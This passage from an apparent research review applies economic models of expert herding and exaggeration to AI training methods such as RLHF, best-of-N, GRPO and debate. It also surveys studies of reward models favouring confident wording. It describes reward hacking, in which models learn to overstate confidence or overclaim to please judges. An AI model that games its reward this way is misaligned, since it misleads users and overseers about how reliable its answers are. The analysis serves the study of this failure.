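Suppose the audience in the first example sees the truth before it judges the expert, but still takes her report to be honest. The weak expert whose honest report is 0.3 can now expect the audience to give her, on average, a 38% chance of being able if she reports 0.3, about 41% if she reports 0.8, and 36% if she reports 1.5. Checking the outcome removes most of the gain from exaggerating and makes large exaggerations hurt her, but a moderate one still helps her slightly.

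This agrees with a more general result about experts who know their own ability and whose audience later sees the truth, a case Trueman (1994) was the first to consider. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that in a version with normal distributions, such an expert always has some incentive to exaggerate if the audience expects her honest best estimate. Marinovic and colleagues add that this incentive matters most when the consensus is precise. If the outcome is very uncertain to begin with, an expert gains little by departing from the consensus, so she plays safe.

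A sceptical audience doesn't remove the incentive either. Suppose the consensus gives house prices a 70% chance of rising, and able experts' evidence is again right 80% of the time and weak experts' evidence 60%. When the evidence points to a fall, an able expert puts the chance of a fall at 63%, and a weak one puts it at 39%. If every expert predicted the outcome she thought more likely, only able experts would ever predict a fall. Predicting a fall would then prove ability even if prices rose, so weak experts would start predicting falls too.

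In the equilibrium Ottaviani and Sørensen describe, able experts follow their evidence, while weak experts whose evidence points to a fall sometimes predict a fall and sometimes a rise. If half of the experts are able, these weak experts predict a fall about 89% of the time, even though they think a rise is more likely.

When the consensus is 90%, even an able expert with evidence of a fall thinks a fall is only 31% likely, but she always predicts one. The audience still rewards her, although it knows exactly how everyone behaves.

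| Prediction | Outcome | Audience's estimate that the expert is able |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall | 68% |
| Rise | Rise | 52% |
| Fall | Rise | 44% |
| Rise | Fall | 24% |

The audience initially puts the chance that the expert is able at 50%. A contrarian prediction raises that estimate by eighteen points if it proves right and lowers it by only six if it proves wrong. A correct conventional prediction barely raises it, because anybody could have made that prediction. The expert therefore exaggerates, even though the audience is rational and always learns the truth.

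As in the contest, a rational audience can allow for the experts' incentives, so its beliefs are right on average. But here the audience loses information, because it can't tell an able expert with good contrary evidence from a weak one who is taking a chance.

Avery and Chevalier (1999) model both tendencies together in *Herding over the career*. Managers herd when they have no private information about their own ability, and depart from the herd too often when they have enough of it. *Career Concerns and Excessive Risk Taking* has a similar result for investment, where an agent who privately knows her ability always invests too much in risky projects, no matter how her pay depends on her reputation.

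*Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) extends the idea to people who take advice. Decision makers who care about their reputation too often contradict public information, including other people's recommendations. Some refuse to consult advisers at all, even when advice is free. Advisers who care only about getting the right outcome expect to be contradicted, so they bias their recommendations. Information is lost on both sides. According to an earlier version, *Strategic Consultation in the Presence of Career Concerns* (2000), these effects don't require a tournament or any competition for a job.

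Courts are an in-between case, because we may never find out whether a ruling was correct. Levy's *Careerist judges* models a judge who wants to show that she can interpret the law. An appeal would reveal whether she got it right, but the chance of an appeal depends on her decision. She too contradicts earlier decisions more often than she should.

### A premium for being the only one

So far the expert has cared only about her own standing. An audience may also value an expert more if nobody else is as good. *Herding and anti-herding* (Effinger and Polborn, 2001) gives a second expert this motive in a model that otherwise resembles Scharfstein and Stein's. If being the only able expert is valuable enough, she always contradicts the first expert, and otherwise she may herd.

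Suppose the second expert thinks the first has a 70% chance of being right. If she agrees and is right, she shares the credit, which is worth 1. If she disagrees and is right, she gets all the credit, which is worth a premium, V. She will disagree if 0.3 × V is greater than 0.7, so V has to exceed about 2.3. Once she disagrees regardless of her own evidence, listeners learn nothing about the world from her statement, because anyone who has heard the first expert could have predicted it.

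Caring about relative standing is not enough by itself to change what experts say. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if experts' signals are independent given the truth, and each expert has a standard expected-utility payoff that depends on all the experts' abilities, then each behaves as if she were alone. This is because nothing she says can change what the audience thinks of her rivals. Relative standing does matter when able experts tend to see the same things, as in Effinger and Polborn's model, or when the audience gives everything to whoever ranks first, a case Ottaviani and Sørensen's result does not cover.

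### Mixing reputation with a contest

Real forecasters probably want to win and to look reliable at the same time. Marinovic and colleagues combine the two motives for forecasters who don't know their own ability. Each forecaster's payoff gives one share of the weight to reputation and the rest to the contest. The reputation weight, θ, is the first share divided by the second, so θ = 1 means that both count equally. With t and v again as the precisions of the signal and the consensus, a forecaster puts this weight on her signal:

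(√(t² + 4vt − 8θv²/(t + v)) − t) / 2v.

When θ is zero, this is the formula for a pure contest. The table gives the results for t = v = 1, where the honest weight is 0.50.

| Reputation weight θ | Reputation's share of the payoff | Weight on signal | Forecast with a signal of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.62 | 6.2 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| 0.75 | 43% | 0.21 | 2.1 |
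| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Forecasters exaggerate when reputation has less than a fifth of the weight and play safe when it has more. At exactly a fifth, the two motives cancel out and everyone reports honestly. As reputation approaches half of the weight, forecasts converge on the consensus. Beyond half, forecasters can again send only coarse messages like "above" and "below", not exact numbers.

Marinovic and colleagues also estimated reputation's share from the *Business Week* growth forecasts, which showed exaggeration. Their estimate of 0.5% was not statistically different from zero, and they concluded that competition was the main motive. But even a small share can matter, because the balancing point depends on the precisions and on the units in which growth is measured. With their estimates, a share of only about 1.3% would have made the forecasts honest, so reputation may have offset a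 noticeable part of the exaggeration that competition encouraged.

### A laboratory test

Researchers can't observe what an expert knew in real markets, so Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022), in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, had students draw balls with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. The shell and core always matched in an informative urn, but their colours were unrelated in an uninformative one. A reporter learned the shell's colour, but not which type of urn the ball came from, and told an evaluator either "blue" or "orange". The evaluator then saw the core and estimated the chance that the urn was informative. The reporter earned more when this estimate was higher, and so wanted to seem well informed.

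Blue cores were always more common. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to say so, but those who saw an orange shell could pretend it was blue. In one treatment, six cores in ten were blue. The core under an orange shell then had a two-thirds chance of being orange, so a reporter with a trusting evaluator did best to tell the truth. In the other treatment, eight cores in ten were blue. The core under an orange shell was then more likely to be blue (57%), so the reporter did best to hide the orange shell.

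Experienced reporters chose the truthful plan 49% of the time in the first treatment and 37% in the second. The difference is in the predicted direction, but reporters often misreported even when honesty could have been an equilibrium. About 41% misreported most of the time in both treatments, and 30% mostly told the truth in both, perhaps because they dislike lying. Only 15% switched between truth-telling and misreporting as the theory predicts.

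Distrust seems to explain some of the misreporting. When the researchers replaced the human evaluators with computers that treated every report as true, truthful plans became 17 percentage points more common in the first treatment and stayed about the same in the second. When the computers instead started from uncertain assumptions and updated them with experience, reporters behaved as they had with humans.

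The human evaluators also made a mistake. Reporters lied more in the second treatment, which made a "blue" report weaker evidence about the urn. Evaluators should therefore have given less weight to whether the report proved correct, but they gave more. After a "blue" report that turned out to be wrong, their average estimate was 30%, when the reporters' actual behaviour justified 44%. The researchers suggest that evaluators mistook accuracy for honesty. This mistake reduced the reward for lying, but not by enough to make honesty the more rewarding choice.

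The experiment is good evidence that people who don't know how reliable they are hide unusual information when the audience will learn the truth. It can't show exaggeration, because the rules allowed reporters to lie only by reporting the more likely colour. Reporters also didn't say how confident they were, and the evaluators always learned the truth, so the experiment does not test the situation Prendergast and Stole describe.

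### Evidence from careers

The models also make different predictions about age. In Prendergast and Stole's model, young managers exaggerate and old ones become rigid. Ottaviani and Sørensen, like Avery and Chevalier, expect the reverse, because young people have had little chance to find out how good they are.

The evidence mostly favours the second view. In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (1998) found that older analysts depart further from the consensus than younger ones, publish earlier and revise less often. The rarer revisions look a little like the rigidity of the old-timers, and publishing early may explain some of the distance, since there is less of a consensus to follow. Lamont (2002), whose work Marinovic and colleagues review, found that older and more established economic forecasters make more extreme and less accurate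 forecasts, which looks more like exaggeration than superior knowledge.

Skilled people sometimes do stray further from the crowd, and an audience is then right to treat that distance as a sign of skill. CFA Institute (2019) summarised research on mutual funds in which the tenth of funds most inclined to follow the crowd earned 2.28% a year less than the tenth most inclined to go against it. Marinovic and colleagues report that Clement and Tse found bold earnings forecasts more accurate than herding ones.

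But other studies in the same review show why boldness is an unreliable signal of ability. Clarke and Subramanian found that forecasters with the best and worst records were bolder than those in the middle. Evgeniou and colleagues found that less skilled analysts became significantly bolder as the environment grew more uncertain, which is when an audience has the most trouble telling them from skilled ones. Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that forecasters who made larger changes to their forecasts also made larger errors. None of these studies separates the wish to look able from the incentive to win a contest or from sincere overconfidence.

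The table lists the conditions under which the models predict that experts will exaggerate or play safe. "Uniqueness" means that the audience gives an extra reward to an expert who is right, or able, when others are not.

| Truth seen later? | Expert knows own ability? | Uniqueness rewarded? | Predicted direction | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Towards the consensus if the audience expects honesty; coarse reports if it is sceptical | Ottaviani and Sørensen |
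| Yes | Yes | No | Away from the consensus if the audience expects honest best estimates; a mixture of boldness and caution if it is sceptical | Ottaviani and Sørensen; Avery and Chevalier |
| No | No | No | All the way to the consensus | Marinovic and colleagues |
| No | Yes | No | Away from the consensus at first, then too little revision | Prendergast and Stole |
| Yes | No | Yes, strongly | Against whatever the previous expert said | Effinger and Polborn |
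| Yes | No | Yes, through a contest | Away from the consensus if reputation has little weight, towards it if reputation has more | Marinovic and colleagues |

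## Which training set-ups create which incentive

Whether an expert exaggerates or is cautious depends mostly on whether the audience learns the truth, whether rivals' statements affect her reward, and whether being different earns extra reward. In AI training, developers determine these three conditions when they choose how to turn verdicts into rewards, and methods that look alike can create different conditions.

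### Single ratings and occasional checks

In the simplest set-up, a judge scores one answer on its own. The truth affects the score only as far as the judge knows it or looks it up. Other models' answers have no effect, so twenty models could all forecast 2% growth without lowering each other's scores. A surprising answer scores better only if the judge enjoys surprise or takes it as a sign of knowledge, as the evaluator does in Prendergast and Stole's model.

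Firm wording can pay even when the claim is conventional. Here is a toy model of how far occasional checks would restrain it, invented for illustration and not taken from the literature. An AI model makes a claim with a true chance p of being right and states a confidence of c. With probability q, somebody checks the claim, and the model loses the Brier penalty, (c − outcome)². Otherwise the judge goes by tone and awards a × c, where a measures her taste for confidence. The expected reward is

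(1 − q)·a·c − q·[(c − p)² + p(1 − p)].

Raising c slightly earns (1 − q)·a per unit in approval and costs 2q(c − p) in expected penalties. The two balance at

c = p + a(1 − q)/(2q),

with a ceiling of 1 and a floor of 0. The table gives the best report for a claim with a 0.6 chance of being right.

| Share of claims checked | Judge likes confidence (a = 0.5) | Judge dislikes confidence (a = −0.5) |
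|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.35 |
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the judge likes confidence, the model maximises its reward by claiming certainty when fewer than about 38% of its claims are checked. If she penalises bold tone, the same formula with the sign reversed makes the model underconfident. An approval reward can therefore encourage either overconfidence or underconfidence, and we need evidence about actual judges to know which column applies.

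The model overstates by the same amount whatever a claim's true chance p is, until it reaches certainty. With half of all claims checked, it adds 0.25, so it states a 0.3 chance as 0.55. A judge who knew this could subtract the 0.25, but not for claims with a true chance above 0.75, because the model states all of those as certain.

This toy model doesn't favour contrarian claims unless the judge rewards surprise. Suppose the AI model can make either a conventional claim that is 90% likely to be right or a surprising one that is 60% likely, and that the judge likes confidence and half of all claims are checked. The conventional claim has an expected reward of 0.20 and the surprising one 0.06. To make the surprising claim the better choice, the judge would have to add a premium of about 0.28 for surprise when a claim isn't checked. If only a quarter of claims were checked, a premium of 0.10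 would be enough, and with no checks any premium would be. Checks therefore restrain both overconfidence and contrarianism, but overconfidence requires a judge who likes confidence, while contrarianism requires one who likes surprise.

### Pairwise preferences

RLHF usually starts from comparisons between two answers. Lambert points out that the Bradley-Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, a and b.

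Answers compete with each other only in the comparisons that developers use to fit the reward model. After that, each answer has a fixed score that doesn't depend on the other answers or on how common it is among them. Whether an answer is true affects its score only if the people who made the comparisons noticed.

Training can also exaggerate a mild preference. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, give the standard result that RLHF multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of a penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose β is 0.2 and a model starts out equally likely to give the firm forecast and the hedged one. If 55% of people prefer the firm one, the trained model will give it 73% of the time. If 70% prefer it, the model will give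 it 99% of the time, so the 30% who wanted hedging have almost no influence.

Some methods keep answers competing during training. In Nash learning from human feedback, which Vojnovic and Yun also describe, an answer's reward is the chance that people prefer it to another answer from the model. If people rank answers consistently, the top-ranked answer still wins, so the model has no incentive to vary its answers. Training rewards variety if preferences are circular, for example if people prefer firm answers to hedged ones, detailed answers to firm ones, and hedged answers to detailed ones. An AI judge may also be easier to sway with an assertive tone when it compares two answers than when it scores a single answer, as *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) found.

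### Picking the best of many answers

In best-of-N selection, a model writes N answers, a judge or reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The model doesn't have to change. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. An answer can get the highest score because it is good or because the judge overrates it, and the more answers there are, the more likely the judge is to overrate at least one of them.

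Suppose 68% of a model's answers are weak, 30% are sound, and 2% are brilliant-sounding overclaims, and a judge scores overclaims highest and weak answers lowest. If the model generates N answers and the user sees only the one with the highest score, the user sees an overclaim whenever at least one of the N answers is an overclaim. The probability of this is 1 − 0.98^N.

| Answers to choose from (N) | User sees a weak answer | User sees a sound answer | User sees an overclaim |
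|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 30% | 2% |
| 4 | 21% | 71% | 8% |
| 8 | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| 16 | 0.2% | 72% | 28% |
| 64 | 0% | 27% | 73% |

Choosing the answer the judge scores highest helps at first because it weeds out weak answers. With more than eight answers to choose from, it does more harm than good, although the judge's average score keeps rising. Selection doesn't change the model, which still overclaims in one answer in fifty and has no aim of impressing anyone.

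Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under common conditions, the winner's true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or changes direction exactly once. It can therefore rise and then fall, but it doesn't have to. If true quality and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, half of the winner's apparent lead is error, but its true quality still rises with N. The risk is greatest when many of the answers the judge scores highest are overclaims.

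*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the same effect in models that control robots. As N grew, selection increasingly favoured actions with over-optimistic scores. These actions aren't meant to persuade anyone, so the result is good evidence that the effect doesn't require an intention to persuade.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that best-of-N can only return answers the model already gives, so whether it finds a rare exploit depends on how rare the exploit is and how many answers are sampled. The paper also cites an upper bound on how far selection can shift a model's output, which is log N − (N − 1)/N on a standard measure of divergence. The bound is only 1.8 for sixteen answers, but such a shift can matter a lot, since selecting from sixteen answers in the example makes overclaims fourteen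 times as common.

Best-of-N also rewards answers that risk a low score for a chance at a high one. Suppose cautious answers always score 6, while bold ones score 9 or 3 with equal probability. Both kinds average 6, so training on the average score would favor neither. But if the judge picks the best of four cautious and four bold answers, a bold one will win 94% of the time.

### Group-relative reinforcement learning

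Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which was used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also compares a model's answers with each other. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and a judge or an answer-checking program scores each one. GRPO subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers that scored above the average more likely and those that scored below it less likely.

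Suppose four answers score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. Their average is 0.75 and their standard deviation is 0.15, so they receive 1.00, 0.33, 0.33 and −1.67. In a winner-take-all contest, the two runners-up would get nothing. Here both receive positive values, and they don't have to split a reward because they tied. This removes the main reason that forecasters move away from the consensus.

Tournament versions don't restore the incentive to differ from rival answers. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) have a judge compare answers in a knockout tournament and train on the resulting ranks. *ArenaFlow* (2026), which builds on this, sets the reward at 1 − rank/(N − 1), where N is the number of answers and the winner has rank zero, so the runner-up in a group of eight still gets 0.86. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a comparison method that sets each answer's reward to its share of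 wins against all the others. Both rules reward an answer for beating more rivals, whether or not it resembles them.

But GRPO can magnify a judge's slight preferences. If seven answers score 0.80 and a firmer one scores 0.81, the firmer one gets an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. Zhang and colleagues argue that this becomes a serious problem as a model improves, because its answers become more alike and their scores get closer together. Noise and irrelevant preferences, such as a preference for longer answers, then dominate the training signal. If the judge instead scored the firmer answer slightly lower, training would push just as strongly against firmness.

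GRPO's division by the spread of rewards also causes overconfidence when no judge is involved. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to state the probability of an event and rewarded them with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Although this is a proper scoring rule, GRPO drove the models in a simulated task to the most extreme probabilities available, 1% or 99%, depending on which outcome was likelier. In predictions about gene experiments, a small language model trained with GRPO had a calibration error of 0.29. Three methods that don't divide by the spread, including GRPO without that step, had errors of 0.04 or less.

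Vojnovic and Yun note that in a group of two, the better answer always receives +1 and the worse one −1, however close their scores are. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the two answers put it at 70% and 80%. The second answer beats the first whenever the event happens, so it receives 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average, although the first has the better expected score. As in the two-forecaster contest, training ends in certainty about the likelier outcome. In larger groups, scores are most spread out when the unlikely outcome occurs, so dividing by that spread shrinks the heavy losses that should deter overconfidence.

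Witkowski and colleagues describe a similar problem in forecasting competitions. Honest forecasts remain optimal if the rivals' average score is subtracted from a forecaster's own score, but not if the forecaster's score is divided by everyone's total, because that total differs between outcomes. Dividing by the total, though, biases forecasts towards the less likely outcome.

### When only the best answer in a set counts

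Some training methods are much more like a contest. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (Walder and Karkhanis, 2025) rewards a set of k answers according to the best one. In the simplest example, a model picks numbers with some random scatter and gets a higher reward the closer a number is to 1, but nothing if it goes over. The larger k is, the closer to 1 the model should aim, because overshooting matters little as long as one number lands just below 1.

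The language model Gemma 2 9B was also trained on mathematics problems. When training rewarded the best of eight answers, a single answer was right 20.7% of the time, compared with 22.2% after ordinary training. But the chance that at least one of sixteen answers was right rose from 42.6% to 48.4%.

When only the best of a set of answers counts, a model can benefit from varying its answers if it is uncertain which will score well. For this case, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) prove in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* that if several answers are equally likely to be the one that scores, the ideal model divides its answers equally among them. If the scores are certain, repeating a single best answer is enough.

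The same logic applies when the chances are unequal. Suppose house prices have a 0.6 chance of falling, and a model earns a reward if at least one of its two independent predictions is right. If it always predicts a fall, it succeeds 60% of the time. Its best strategy is to predict a fall 60% of the time, which raises its success rate to 76%. The other 40% of its predictions are contrarian, the same split as among the ten forecasters competing for a prize. This is good for a user who sees both predictions and can test them, but not for one who sees a single prediction and accepts it without question.

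### Consultancy and debate

A consultant's reward is the judge's belief in the answer it defends. It has no opponent, so its incentives are the same as under a single rating, except that it has more room to argue. If the answer is assigned, the consultant can be overconfident but can't choose a contrarian claim. Open consultancy lets the model choose its answer, so the model can make both errors.

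In debates with assigned sides, each debater's reward depends directly on its rival, because one's gain is the other's loss. Kenton and colleagues mention earlier experiments that trained debaters this way and gave them the wrong answer to defend half the time. The debaters can't choose their answers, so they can't stand out with an unusual one. Exactly one of them is right, so if each claims to be 90% sure, they will be overconfident by 40 percentage points on average. This gap results from the assignment and is weak evidence of how firmly a model would state a claim of its own. It would be more useful to measure whether the firmer debater wins more often when both are equally likely to be right.

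Debaters can also choose their own answers. In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both may choose the same one. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Bob gains from disagreeing only if Bali survives Alice's objections, and Alice does best to open with the destination that is hardest to beat.

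With only two debaters, neither needs to stand out from many competitors, so both may settle on the same answer, as two sellers settle on the same spot in a street. If lying is harder than refuting a lie, that answer will be true, and overclaiming will only give the opponent something to attack. If the judge can't follow the refutation, the debaters will settle on the most convincing answer. Irving and colleagues also discuss debates with more than two agents. The contrarian incentive might return if only one of many agents could win.

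Kenton and colleagues use a less symmetrical game, in which the critic only responds to the other player's solution and gains whatever share of the judge's votes the solution loses. In one version, they instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but a critic that did so would usually earn very little. The reward favours objecting to everything, as Effinger and Polborn's second expert does when the premium for uniqueness is high. If the critic always objects, the judge learns nothing from the objection itself and can learn only from the critic's arguments.

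Adding an opponent doesn't guarantee that the reward depends on what is true. Elasky and colleagues found that on code and logic tasks, debate improved the judge's verdicts only when the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge could alone.

| Set-up | How the truth enters the reward | Do other answers matter? | When being different pays | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
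| Single rating | What the judge knows or checks | No | The judge likes surprise | Overconfidence if the judge likes firm tone, underconfidence if not |
| Pairwise preferences with a reward model | What the raters noticed | Only while developers collect data | Raters like surprise | As above, but stronger than the raters' own taste |
| Best-of-N | Through the score | Yes, only the top answer counts | Unusual answers have more variable scores | More overclaims as N grows |
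| GRPO | Through the judge or an answer check | Yes, through the average and spread | Unusual answers score higher | Small tastes magnified; overconfident probabilities even with an answer check |
| Reward for the best of a set | Through the judge or an answer check | Yes, only the best counts | It is uncertain which answer will score | Some less likely claims |
| Consultancy | What the judge knows or checks | No | Never if assigned; otherwise as for a single rating | As for a single rating |
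| Debate with assigned sides | Through the judge and the opponent | Yes | Never, as there is no choice | Firm tone on both sides if it wins |
| Debate with free choice | Through the judge and the opponent | Yes | The answer survives objections | Both sides move to the answer hardest to beat |

### How a trained model differs from a forecaster

Experts such as forecasters may hide unusual evidence or defend old positions to protect their reputations and careers. These motives have no direct counterpart for a model in these set-ups, because each answer earns its own reward and the judge keeps no record of the model's earlier answers.

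Training can still select for behaviour that looks strategic. Suppose a model states a 60% chance sometimes as "probably" and sometimes as "certainly", roughly at random. If "certainly" gets higher scores, each round of training makes that wording more common. The model's answers will end up much like those of a forecaster who has worked out what the judge likes, even if the model has done no such reasoning.

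In the economic models, a sceptical audience learns how much experts exaggerate and discounts what they say, but a frozen reward model or AI judge never adjusts, so the same exaggeration keeps working. The penalty for drifting from the original model does limit exaggeration, much as investment losses restrain the manager in Prendergast and Stole's model. But this penalty doesn't depend on whether answers are true, so it would equally hinder correcting a model that was overconfident to begin with. Fresh ratings of the model's new answers could restore some scepticism.

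Training may also instil a habit that is cruder than a forecaster's case-by-case calculation. In the toy model, suppose the judge likes confidence, and that half of all claims are about mathematics and always checked, while the rest are about history and never checked. A model that can tell the two subjects apart does best to state a 0.6 chance as 0.6 in mathematics and as 1 in history. A model that can't tell them apart does best to say 0.85 in both, because it faces a check half the time. Checking the mathematics would then make this model less overconfident about history, but the lack of checks in history would make it overconfident about mathematics.

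### What to look for in experiments

If a judge's preference for firm answers causes overconfidence, training should raise a model's confidence more than its accuracy, and a judge who dislikes a bold tone should have the opposite effect. Checking claims more often should shrink both effects. Picking the judge's favorite of N answers should make overclaims more common as N grows, even without training. If overconfidence comes from GRPO dividing by the standard deviation of rewards, it should also appear when the rewards come from real outcomes. A fair test of approval rewards therefore needs a comparison model trained with the same algorithm on real outcomes.

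It is harder to predict when training will encourage contrarian claims. An incentive to differ from other answers should produce them only when one of several competitors takes the whole reward, or when only the best of a set counts. Ordinary RLHF has neither feature, so a judge's preference for surprising claims is a more likely cause. To show that judges have this preference, an experiment would have to compare surprising and conventional claims that are equally likely to be true and equally firmly worded.

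## Do human ratings make models overconfident?

Human raters miss more errors in answers that sound assertive, and they choose hedged answers slightly less often than plain ones. But they don't seem to want emphatic certainty. Much of the overconfidence seems to arise later, when a reward model and a training algorithm turn mild preferences into strong ones.

Researchers have three ways to measure a model's confidence. They can ask it for a number, such as 7 out of 10; classify its wording, such as "perhaps" or "I'm certain"; or read its token probabilities. Token probabilities are the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text, such as the letters A to D in a multiple-choice test.

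A model's wording can sound more certain than its confidence scores. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, describes a model that answers fifty trivia questions with 70% confidence, gets 35 right, and words every answer as "The answer is X". Its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated, but anyone who trusts its wording will be wrong 30% of the time. DeVilling blames RLHF, arguing that raters penalise admissions of ignorance. The argument is philosophical and includes no experiments, but experiments elsewhere support part of it.

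### How raters treat firm and hedged answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether tone affects which errors raters notice. The researchers had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain. One group of crowdworkers scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error, to estimate the true error rates.

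The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, and they missed more in assertive answers than in cautious ones. Cautious answers contained fewer factual errors than answers written without any instruction about tone, apparently because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more.

Assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68. Good answers may come across as assertive, so this doesn't show that a firm tone raises scores. The instruction to be cautious also required the model to sound "defensive" and unfamiliar with the topic. Low scores for such answers are weak evidence of how raters would treat a well-informed answer that gives a 70% chance.

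In a separate analysis, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. A model trained on such scores would often score higher by guessing than by admitting it didn't know.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked at four preference datasets, one of them synthetic, that developers had used to train a reward model. They counted expressions of certainty and uncertainty in the chosen and rejected texts.

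| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
|---|---|---|
| Expressions of certainty | 2.72% | 2.95% |
| Expressions of uncertainty | 4.47% | 5.02% |

Both kinds of expression were slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, raters chose plain text 9% more often than emphatic text. They chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. This bias is small, and raters still chose hedged text over plain text in more than 45% of comparisons.

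Even this small bias may come from a preference for correct answers rather than a dislike of hedging. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to express their certainty while answering exam questions, 53% of the confident answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who cared only about correctness would therefore also reject hedged answers more often.

A bias against hedging can make a model sound overconfident even if raters dislike emphasis. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and only the opening words of a model's answer. They relied on the model nearly 90% of the time when it opened with a phrase such as "I'm certain it's", and about as often when the opening was plain. When the opening was hedged, they chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time. A model therefore gains almost as much trust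 by dropping hedges as by expressing certainty.

### How reward models treat stated confidence

Zhou and colleagues also tested the reward model trained on these datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, followed by openings such as "I think it's" with no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The order roughly matches the raters' preferences, but the gaps are far larger. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time. In the datasets, they chose it only a little more than half the time. The comparison is rough, because the answers in the datasets differ in many ways besides wording.

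In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models on complete answers. They took pairs of answers from the benchmark RewardBench, which labels one answer in each pair as better, and added a random confidence score to the end of each answer, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). When the two answers were otherwise identical, the reward models consistently rated the one with the high confidence score above the other, whether the answer was good or bad. When the better answer had a low confidence score and the worse one a high score, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they had without any confidence scores.

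All the reward models that Leng and colleagues tested favored high stated confidence to some degree. This bias weakened, but didn't disappear, when they removed an instruction explaining the confidence scale. The answer stayed the same and the confidence scores were random, so the stated confidence caused the higher reward.

A judge who can't check an answer has some reason to mark it down if the writer doubts it. It is less clear how the reward models learned to prefer high confidence scores. Preference datasets generally don't contain such scores, so raters can't have taught the preference directly. The models may have extended a preference for a confident tone to numbers, or treated "Confidence: 2" as a low grade for the answer.

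### What training does to stated confidence

Leng and colleagues then trained two small models, Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B, with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF. They write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but their figures are mixed. Llama3-8B's calibration error fell in nine of twelve comparisons. When Mistral-7B answered without explaining its reasoning, its calibration error rose on five of six tests, but by less than two percentage points.

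Calibration error can fall while confidence rises, if accuracy rises more. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its accuracy plus its calibration error equals its average stated confidence. Otherwise, the sum is an upper limit on that average. The table shows this sum for Llama3-8B when it answered directly. The last column comes from a second training run. A quarter of that run's single-turn training questions also asked for a confidence score, so the reward model scored the model's stated confidence along with its answers.

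| Test | Before RLHF: confidence / accuracy | After ordinary RLHF | After RLHF with confidence scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 98% / 12% | 99% / 11% | 100% / 10% |
| Science | 97% / 87% | 98% / 91% | 100% / 90% |
| Common sense | 93% / 72% | 94% / 76% | 100% / 77% |
| Common misconceptions | 87% / 41% | 89% / 47% | 99% / 44% |
| Counting objects | 99% / 48% | 100% / 49% | 100% / 50% |
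| Professional knowledge | 91% / 48% | 91% / 50% | 100% / 50% |

Llama3-8B was already badly overconfident before RLHF. Ordinary RLHF raised its stated confidence by two points at most, and its accuracy usually rose by more. In the second run, its stated confidence was near certainty on every test. Its confidence scores, which had barely separated right answers from wrong ones before RLHF, no longer separated them at all. Mistral-7B changed in the same direction, but much less.

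Leng and colleagues repeated the second run with a reward model retrained to remove its bias toward high confidence scores. Llama3-8B then had a lower calibration error on all six tests, even though the training questions again included requests for confidence scores. The bias was therefore at least partly responsible for the overconfidence. This is the most direct evidence that an approval reward causes overconfidence in stated numbers, but it comes from small models, and people never rated the confidence statements.

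The evidence about wording is similar but weaker. Zhou and colleagues compared three models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family. The base model and the one fine-tuned on examples hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the RLHF model did the opposite. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions. The versions differed in other ways besides the raters' influence, so the comparison doesn't isolate the raters' effect. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B in answers that raters considered equally good. They call this evidence preliminary because the two models also differ in other ways.

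### What training does to token probabilities

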